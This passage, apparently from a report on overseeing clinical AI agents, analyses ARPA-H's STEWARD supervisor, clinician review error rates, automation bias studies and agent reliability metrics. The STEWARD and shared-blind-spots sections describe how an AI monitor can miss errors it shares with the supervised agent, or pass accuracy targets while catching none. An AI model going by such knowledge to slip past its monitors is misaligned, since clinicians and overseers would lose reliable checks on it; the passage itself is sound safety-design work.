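Stanford's supervisor is called STEWARD and has $14.9 million from ARPA-H. Vuong (2026), in *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*, describes three stages, and ARPA-H adds that each uses more computing power than the one before. Take the proposal to raise the woman's spironolactone from 25 to 50 mg:

1. An outlier filter compares the patient and the recommendation with data from clinical trials, or with past decisions and guidelines where trials have nothing to offer. A 71-year-old going from 25 to 50 mg looks ordinary. A patient on dialysis would not.
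2. Rule-based screening checks the facts behind the recommendation, including her history, the dose and drug interactions. It could stop the order because her potassium is 5.6, or because she has just started trimethoprim, an antibiotic that also raises potassium.
3. An auditing agent examines the clinical agent's reasoning and decision in depth, and writes a reason for each claim that a person can inspect. Its findings go back to improve the system.

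Running a quick check on every case and a thorough one on a few makes sense, but the quick check can screen out cases that need the thorough one. In the version of this case where the 5.6 is in a scanned letter and the laboratory table shows an old 4.6, the patient looks ordinary and the value in the table passes the rules. If only suspicious cases go to the auditor, this one never reaches the stage most likely to open the letter. Also sending the auditor a random sample of ordinary-looking cases would show how often this happens.

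Speed may be a problem too. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in under a second by the end of the second year, and an in-depth audit will probably take longer. A dose change can wait a few minutes more easily than a reply to a patient who is typing.

People in the programme disagree about whether the supervisor will be harder to build than the clinical agent. Haider Warraich, who manages ADVOCATE, told Fierce Healthcare that it will be. Akshay Chaudhari, who co-leads STEWARD, told Vuong that it is usually easier to be the critic than the artist. Euan Ashley, another of STEWARD's leaders, explained that several treatments may be right for a patient, so STEWARD looks for the smaller number of wrong ones. Spotting those does seem easier than planning months of treatment. But the supervisor also has to notice when the clinical agent failed to act when it should have, and it has to work for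 any disease.

Ashley also called STEWARD an assistive tool that gives physicians more time for specialised decisions, a milder description than ARPA-H's language about getting past approval.

Chaudhari has worked on a monitor for radiology AI that is similar to STEWARD but simpler (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025). It is modelled on asking several experts for a consensus, and it estimates how far to trust the AI's answer on each scan. Whether a scan shows a bleed has one right answer, though, so disagreement is a clearer warning there than it would be for a furosemide dose.

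### Shared blind spots

In the earlier example, the agent kept 800 cases, with 10 errors among them. The developer could add a supervisor to check these cases. To test the supervisor, the developer plants 100 errors in sound proposals, such as a dose ten times too high or a drug the patient is allergic to. The supervisor finds 90. If it also missed 10 percent of the agent's own errors, only one of the 10 would get past it.

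Real errors may be much harder for the supervisor to catch. Suppose five of the 10 come from something both systems share, such as the missing letter or a falsehood that both models learned in training, and the supervisor misses 90 percent of errors like these. It misses 10 percent of the other five. On average it then misses 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 of the 10, so the clinic gets five errors in 800 cases instead of the one it expected. The confidence threshold makes this worse because it has already removed the cases in which the agent had low confidence. The agent made the remaining errors with high confidence, and a second language model may well miss them too.

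These numbers are invented, but models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Buying the supervisor from another vendor therefore helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

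ARPA-H requires teams to develop and train the supervisor independently of the clinical agent, partly so that it won't simply agree with the agent. But both will draw on records from the same health systems, so a result missing from those records will be missing for both. OpenAI is also a partner in STEWARD and, according to UpDoc (2026), in one of the clinical agents that STEWARD may supervise. Neither team has said that the two systems will use the same model. The evaluator should ask whether they will, because two products built on one model could fail on the same cases even if separate teams trained them.

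The supervisor could meet ARPA-H's accuracy target without catching any of the clinical agent's errors. By the second round, it should be able to judge the agent's accuracy more than 95 percent of the time. But if the agent makes 10 errors in 800 cases, a supervisor that approves everything is right 98.75 percent of the time. The clinic therefore needs to know what share of the agent's errors the supervisor catches and how many sound proposals it stops. If it wrongly stops 5 percent of the 790 sound proposals, clinicians will have about 40 extra cases to review, compared with at most 10 errors caught.

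To estimate the share of errors it catches, clinicians have to review many of the cases that both systems passed. If five errors remain in about 800 such cases, a random sample of 80 has only about a 41 percent chance of containing any of them.

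## Making the clinician's review catch errors

Every proposal at A2 and every case the agent hands over goes to a clinician, who can remove the agent's errors but can also add new ones, for example by refusing a dose increase that the patient needed.

### When review lowers the error rate

Call the agent's error rate e. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that the reviewing clinician notices and corrects. The wrong-override rate, w, is the share of the agent's correct proposals that the reviewer changes into errors. A patient gets the wrong treatment either because the agent was wrong and the reviewer missed it, or because the agent was right and the reviewer spoiled it. The error rate after review is therefore:

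e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of an agent's errors and spoils 1 percent of its sound proposals. If the agent is wrong in 3 percent of cases, the reviewer misses errors in 1.2 percent of cases and introduces them in another 0.97 percent, so the error rate falls to about 2.2 percent. If the agent is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, the same reviewer misses errors in 0.4 percent and introduces them in 0.99 percent, so the error rate rises to about 1.4 percent. Review reduces errors only when the agent's error rate is above w/(w + c), where w is the share of sound proposals the reviewer spoils and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. In this example, that threshold is about 1.6 percent.

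| Agent's error rate | After review: c = 60%, w = 1% | After review: c = 30%, w = 1% | After review: c = 60%, w = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Break-even | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

Wrong overrides matter more as the agent improves. Suppose an agent is wrong 1 percent of the time. A reviewer who caught every error but changed 1 percent of the agent's correct proposals to wrong ones would only lower the error rate to 0.99 percent.

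The formula counts all errors equally, but a clinic should give dangerous errors more weight. In 1,000 proposals, the agent with the 1 percent error rate makes ten errors. Suppose two are dangerous, such as doubling spironolactone at a potassium of 5.6, and the clinic counts each as 20 times as harmful as a minor error. Without review, the harm is 2 × 20 + 8 = 48. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of both kinds reduces this to 19.2 but adds 9.9 wrong overrides. If those are all minor, such as delaying a furosemide increase by three days, the total is about 29, so the clinic has more errors than without review but much less harm. If the reviewer's own errors were dangerous as often as the agent's, the total would be about 67, and the clinic would be better off without the review.

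### Physicians given wrong advice

Nobody has measured c and w for an agent that adjusts heart failure medicines. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave physicians bad advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. The physicians' top diagnosis was right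 in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

If the second group did as well as the first on its three cases with sound advice, it must have got about 62 percent of the cases with faulty advice right. That is close to the 60 percent catch rate assumed above, but not quite the same measure, because some physicians may have reached the right diagnosis without reading the advice. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

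Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a clinic would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often they would do so in clinical practice.

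Readers also miss more when the AI fails to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez covers, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. This is worrying for the heart failure agent, because a clinician who is used to it flagging problems may not look for the patient it hasn't flagged.

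Physicians don't always defer to the AI, however. In a study reported in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, their accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21 percent. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could tell from physicians' notes who had used the chatbot's assessments only a little better than chance. This suggests the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot, but not that they would have noticed its errors.

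Clinicians may not learn from results which advice to trust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians who treated 60 fictitious patients one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were worthless, because in the first experiment 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians saw each outcome immediately and still generally trusted the labels. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

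This may be partly because people who believe a label stop collecting evidence against it. If the agent keeps describing certain patients as poor candidates for a higher dose, the cardiologist will rarely see such a patient do well on one. Physicians in the experiment had only the label and the outcome to go on, so a cardiologist with a full record might do better. But the experiment suggests that a clinic shouldn't count on experience alone to expose a bad agent.

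### Drafted replies to patients

Approving AI-drafted replies to patients is a more routine kind of review. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 58 percent of GPT-4's drafts were acceptable without editing and that 7 percent would have been unsafe if sent unedited. GPT-4 is old, and the unsafe share is presumably lower with current models. But if 7 in 100 drafts were unsafe and reviewers caught 60 percent of those, about three unsafe messages would still go out for every 100 drafts.

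A Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that AI drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). This kind of error is hard to catch because a reviewer can't detect missing context by reading the draft more carefully. For example, a reply telling the woman with swollen ankles to cut down on salt may be friendly and correct but fail to warn her that many salt substitutes are dangerous with spironolactone.

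A draft's tone doesn't help clinicians spot errors either. In one small study covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, GPT-3.5's replies scored significantly higher than doctors' replies for empathy and readability but not for accuracy. The reviewed studies mostly assess the drafts, but a clinic needs to know how many unsafe drafts its own clinicians correct when they are tired late in the day.

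### Review after months of practice

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, but a clinician at the invented clinic will approve doses for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first and 12 percent by the second year.

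The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have grown tired of disagreeing with it, and the rejection rate doesn't show which. Follow-up scans offer limited evidence about wrong overrides. After radiologists overruled the AI to diagnose a clot, they and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54 percent of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of those clots may never have existed, but others may have dissolved with treatment, and not every patient had another scan.

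The catch rate will probably fall as the agent improves. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor reliable systems poorly and become less vigilant when errors are rare. Suppose the invented clinic's agent proposes 500 dose increases a month. At an error rate of 3 percent, the reviewers see 15 errors a month, and at 0.4 percent they see two. If their catch rate drops from 60 to 30 percent because they have stopped expecting errors, the break-even error rate rises from 1.6 to 3.2 percent. Review that was useful with the old agent could therefore become harmful with a better one.

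Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". However, their position paper draws mainly on other fields, including software development, and the direct medical evidence for lost skill is more limited than that conclusion suggests.

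The evidence that using AI may weaken clinicians' own skills comes largely from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after AI entered routine use. The share in which the endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Sánchez treats this as an early signal because the study had no control group and changes in the patient mix or the season might explain the drop.

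A Norwegian trial has since failed to find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 colonoscopies in total. They counted the procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
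|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at finding polyps after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, but its own interval is wide and it counts adenomas instead of larger polyps. The experienced Norwegians also did no better while using the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

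The two studies neither prove nor rule out loss of skill. The risk may be lower in colonoscopy than in dose approval, because the endoscopist still steers the instrument and searches the bowel wall, while a clinician who only approves doses no longer chooses them. Having each reviewer at the clinic adjust some patients' medicines without the agent every month would be a low-effort precaution.

### Does a clinician improve on AI alone?

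The break-even formula predicts that adding a clinician to a good enough AI will make the results worse. Several studies have found this, at least for written cases.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians evidently missed a lot of good advice, but the trial didn't measure why. They might have prompted the model badly, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

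Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found something similar across many fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the human alone when the human was the stronger partner, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

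Even with newer models, physicians using AI have not clearly outperformed the AI alone. *RareLens* (2026) tested an AI for rare diseases on the whole course of a case. The AI alone succeeded in 21.3 percent of cases, physicians using it in 10.0 percent, and unaided physicians in 0.8 percent. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. But physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

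AI helps many physicians, and it seems to help most where they know least. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote their own plans, then revised them after seeing an AI's recommendations. Their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5 to 70.0 percent overall, and from 30.2 to 60.4 percent on specialist cases. Most failures in their original plans were omissions, such as a missing safety check before treatment, and very few revisions made a plan worse. The exact figures are imprecise because only nine physicians took part.

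The invented clinic still has reason to keep its reviewer, who can telephone the woman with swollen ankles and learn about the ibuprofen. In the terms of the meta-analysis, this gives the human a strength that the AI lacks. In written cases, the AI and the physician read the same text, so a physician who knows less than the AI has little to add. The studies therefore make it hard to defend a review in which the clinician only rereads what the agent has already read.

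Sánchez offers another explanation, that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much thought as making one. AI has helped clinicians most with tasks like mammography, where it marks a spot for the radiologist to look at. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Sánchez says the explanation is untested, but it fits the advice to show the clinician dated, linked facts instead of a paragraph of argument.

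### Google's g-AMIE

Few studies have examined the review step itself. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) does so with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later opens both alongside the full transcript in an interface called the clinician cockpit. The physician can edit anything before sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until then, so this is approval before the action, but the physician doesn't have to be present for the interview.

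The team chose the medical conditions and had a clinical examination laboratory write 60 scenarios about them. Patient actors played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

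Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Raters judged the overall quality of reviewed cases favourably 68.3 percent of the time for g-AMIE, 35.0 percent for the physicians and 43.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and assistants. The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios.

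But their edits did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses overall. The raters judged the edited diagnosis better than the original in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. When the same reviewers edited the work of the human interviewers, they improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios for the physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and assistants. This is consistent with the formula, since a better draft has fewer errors to catch and more correct content that an edit could make worse.

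The figure of 13 in 60 is not an estimate of w, because a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that a correct diagnosis became a wrong one. The effect on treatment plans was also less pronounced. Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates clinicians, because the reviewers were new to the cockpit and to this way of working. Even so, wrong overrides look like a real problem. Free editing may make them more likely, because a reviewer who can rewrite every line has many chances to make a good note worse. The invented clinic could let its reviewers only approve the dose, refuse it, or enter a different one with a reason.

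### Time, volume and timing

The clinic's 500 proposals a month come to about 24 per working day. Reading the evidence list for each takes roughly a minute. If one proposal in five also needs an eight-minute phone call, the daily total is 24 + 5 × 8 = 64 minutes. A clinic that fits the work between appointments might find 20 minutes for it, and will first skip the phone calls, which are the part of the review that the agent can't replace.

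None of the studies above establishes how many proposals one person can review properly, so the clinic has to find its own limit by tracking how the catch rate changes with the length of the queue. It also has to decide what happens when the queue exceeds that limit. After a long weekend, 60 proposals may be waiting, which would take more than two and a half hours to review at the same pace. Reviewers usually respond by speeding up. It is safer to sort the queue by urgency, call in a second reviewer and let the least urgent changes wait.

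A clinician should review each order before it takes effect, but not necessarily as soon as the agent proposes it. The clinic could set aside an hour for review late each morning, once the laboratory results are in, and send only urgent cases to the reviewer immediately. The software should also show all the proposals for one patient together, while still requiring a separate approval for each. A reviewer who sees a furosemide increase on Tuesday and a spironolactone increase on Thursday may accept both, although the pair would have looked wrong side by side.

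### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't anchor them. For the woman with swollen ankles, the screen would first show her weights, blood results and medicines. The clinician would enter a dose before seeing that the agent proposes 80 mg.

It is plausible that clinicians catch more errors if they make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared specialists who judged first with others who worked alongside the AI from the start. The second group did about as well, and in some cases better. Everett and colleagues also found benefits whether clinicians used the AI before or after making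 their own judgment. Judging first also takes longer and loses some of the benefit the clinic bought the agent for.

A reasonable compromise is to require clinicians to record their own decision before seeing the agent's proposal for the riskiest changes and for a random tenth of the rest. Even if this doesn't make reviewers more accurate, it gives the clinic a record of how often clinician and agent disagree when neither has influenced the other. If they disagree on 15 percent of those cases but reviewers change only 2 percent of the proposals they see without deciding first, the reviewers are probably deferring to the agent.

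Another option is to warn the reviewer about suspicious cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of them with planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red rating produced by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

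Half the cases in that trial contained an error, so a red light was usually worth heeding. Errors would be rarer at the clinic, and most red lights would be false alarms. Suppose the agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 proposals, and the light turns red for 7 of them and for 10 percent of the 990 sound proposals. Only about one in 15 of the 106 red lights would then mark a real error. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore them or start changing sound doses. Like a supervisory agent, the lights would also miss any error that the models share with the agent.

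### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The clinic can measure its reviewers' catch rate by putting known errors into the review queue and counting how many they stop. Airport security tests its baggage screeners similarly. If a reviewer approves a planted order, the software must keep it from reaching the pharmacy and immediately tell the reviewer that it was planted.

The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. A tenfold overdose is easy to spot, so using it would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Better tests include a potassium result from seven weeks ago, a result that belongs to another patient, a weight gain recorded in kilograms when the patient meant pounds, and a dose that looks sensible but is too high given the patient's last three increases. The clinic should report the catch rate separately for each kind of error, because reviewers who stop nearly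 every wrong dose may still miss most of the old blood results.

It takes a while to get a usable estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 72 percent. Planting one error in every 50 proposals would give the clinic ten a month, so reaching 50 would take five months. Planting errors more often would be faster, but reviewers who see an error every few minutes are more alert than in normal work, so the measured catch rate would be higher than their usual one.

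Wrong overrides are much easier to count, because each one leaves a record of what the reviewer refused or changed. If the reviewer overrides the agent 30 times a month, a second cardiologist can look at all 30 cases without knowing which dose came from the agent and which from the reviewer. The clinic would then have an estimate of w within a few months, with little extra work. Discussions of oversight rarely mention w, which is odd given how strongly it affects the result when the agent is good.

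Mitchell and colleagues suggest further warning signs, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who no longer opens the linked evidence when the stakes are higher. They also point out that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people will adjust their behavior to improve their scores once the scores count against them. A clinician whose catch rate appears in an annual appraisal has a reason to refuse anything slightly unusual, which raises w. The clinic would do better to respond to missed errors with a break, a shorter queue or a clearer screen.

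### Making it possible to refuse

A reviewer who notices an error still has to act on it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI has flagged it as highly suspicious. Overruling the AI would spare the patient unnecessary and possibly harmful care, but the endocrinologist would have to write a justification, reassure the patient and risk blame if the AI turned out to be right. Many clinicians would order the biopsy instead.

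A dose screen can have the same imbalance. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a form, a tired reviewer will approve. The clinic can ask for one short reason for either choice. Refusing the furosemide leaves the swelling untreated, so the clinic also has to decide what happens next. The patient needs a call, another plan or an appointment, and the reviewer needs someone to pass the case to. The agent shouldn't be able to resubmit the same proposal an hour later in different words.

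Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers shouldn't benefit when an output is approved, and that managers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The clinic therefore shouldn't pay reviewers by the number of proposals they clear, or let the manager who promised savings from the agent decide how much time is set aside for review.

### The dispute over clinician oversight

Toro-Tobon and colleagues think better screens won't be enough. They call the clinician in the loop a flawed solution that shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They argue that it depends on the fragile assumption that people already working at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably detect the errors of complex systems.

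Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, describe the safeguard as "symbolic reassurance". They point to time pressure, but also argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on a huge scale and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. They want AI to be one contributor to a clinical discussion, community-owned bodies to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that build and deploy the tools to bear liability.

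The point about scale seems right, and it applies well beyond inequity. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis episodes and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen those alerts one patient at a time, and no single alert could have revealed the pattern. Even a perfect reviewer at the invented clinic might approve 20 reasonable doses without noticing that the agent gives older women smaller increases than men, so somebody also has to review the doses in aggregate.

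Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, said in an interview with Michigan Law that clinicians are often not good at catching AI errors, and that many places won't have a clinician to check for them. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to check it is little use in a town without one. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) argues that leaving final responsibility to the physician poorly reflects how modern medicine works. Price still expects humans to stay in the loop in many settings for a long time. Price wants hospitals to specify what each person in the loop is there to do, equip them to do it, and monitor how well the human and AI perform together.

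Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who defend oversight, agree that a clinician's involvement alone does not make it meaningful. In a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they name four conditions that would: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene.

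Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether hospitals will meet such conditions. The invented clinic could probably meet them, with an hour a day and a second cardiologist for the refusals. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that clinicians in many poorer countries have enormous patient loads, so a model that assumes a clinician is always available is unrealistic and may add risk. The four conditions may also be necessary, but they are not sufficient. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, time for each case and complete freedom to ignore the AI, and the bad advice still worsened their performance.

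*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI alone can outperform humans with access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. This contradicts the old belief in medical informatics that a person with a computer does better than either alone. The paper calls for studies in live clinics before anyone decides whether humans should stay in the loop. ARPA-H is already funding a supervisory agent so that clinicians won't have to approve everything.

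Physicians' organisations, by contrast, are moving towards keeping clinicians in control. The American Medical Association's June policy keeps prescribing tools under the treating physician's direction and sets no error rate below which the physician could step back. Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors and dentists, also emphasises systems in which a clinician signs off the output, although it discusses the limits of that approach.

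The case for removing review is strongest where the agent's errors are rare and mild and the reviewer has no information that the agent lacks. Booking a blood test meets both conditions, which is why the clinic put it at A3. Raising a dose is different because a phone call can reveal new facts and a single missed error can put someone in hospital. The clinic should keep approving those changes for now. But if its own figures showed that reviewers caught few dangerous errors and changed many sound doses for the worse, even with enough time and a good screen, still requiring a signature would be more a matter of habit than of protecting patients.

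## Setting a reliability target and the number of cases needed to show it

How often the agent gets a dose change wrong partly determines whether a clinician still needs to approve it. Vendors usually report average accuracy, which is a poor guide to reliability on tasks with many steps.

Suppose the invented agent needs 20 steps to get from a message about swollen ankles to a new prescription and a follow-up test. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 20 succeed in only 82 percent of cases (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is 98 percent.

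Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives only a rough guide, because real steps aren't independent. A wrong weight at step 2 can make every later step wrong, while a rule layer may stop an error before it causes harm. Still, the multiplication shows how an agent can be good at every step and poor at the whole task. The clinic should therefore count finished cases, in which the right patient gets the right dose and the follow-up is booked.

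The chance of at least one error also grows over time, because the same woman will need many dose reviews. If the agent gets each review right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets eight in a row right only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

### Running the same case again

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions of code and keep one that works, but a clinic can't do this with a patient's medicines.

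Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of reliability, including one for the consistency of outcomes. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

These measures separate the two agents from the earlier example. Agent A fails on the same ten patients in every 100, and agent B has a random 10 percent chance of error on everyone:

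| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| pass@8 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

The clinic has to read consistency alongside accuracy, because A scores a perfect 1 despite its ten errors.

Current agents are a mixture of A and B. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks in a working copy of a hospital record system. The tasks came from real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists, and needed 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, completed 46.3 percent of the tasks in a single run and 28.0 percent in all three runs. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, only about 10 percent would have succeeded in all three runs, so some tasks were reliably easy for it. It completed 57.4 percent at least once, so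 the result changed from run to run on about 29 percent of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of airline customer service. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one. Neither benchmark covers medicine, and the airline test had only 26 usable tasks, so a clinic can't assume the exact figures apply to it.

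The agents also tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Order can matter in a clinic, because an agent that looks up potassium before choosing a dose may choose differently from one that picks the dose first and then looks for evidence to support it.

### Rewording, missing data and confidence

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 90 to 81 percent scores 0.9. They made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed the format of the data and reworded the instructions. Most models performed well despite the failures and new formats, but many did worse with reworded instructions. This matters for an agent that must recognise "my shoes feel tight" and "I can't get my boots on" as the same complaint.

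The weakness also shows up in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists. Each question has ten variants that change some detail about the patient but not the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original questions.

Missing data can be harder to handle than unfamiliar wording. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues told an agent to order a new test of long-term blood sugar if the last result was more than a year old. When the record had no result, the agent sometimes ordered the test and sometimes did nothing. The invented clinic could test for this problem by deleting potassium results, dates and medicines from past cases. When a potassium result is missing, the agent should usually stop and ask for a new one, so the clinic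 should score how often it stops rather than how often it still guesses the dose.

The agent's confidence needs testing too. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their accuracy better than it used to, but that on general assistant tasks the models had not become noticeably better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence in every case and is right in 90 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to escalate.

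The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. The agent that always claims 90 percent scores 0.09. One that claims 99 percent when it is right and 10 percent when it is wrong scores about 0.001.

### From a list of harms to a target

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A single target for all errors is therefore not much use. Chen and colleagues write that clinical agents must be more than 95 percent accurate to keep patients safe, but they don't derive the figure. At 500 dose increases a month, a 5 percent error rate means 25 errors a month, with consequences that could range from a late phone call to a cardiac arrest. Rabanser and colleagues exclude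 safety violations from their overall score for this reason.

The invented clinic could set its target for dose increases like this:

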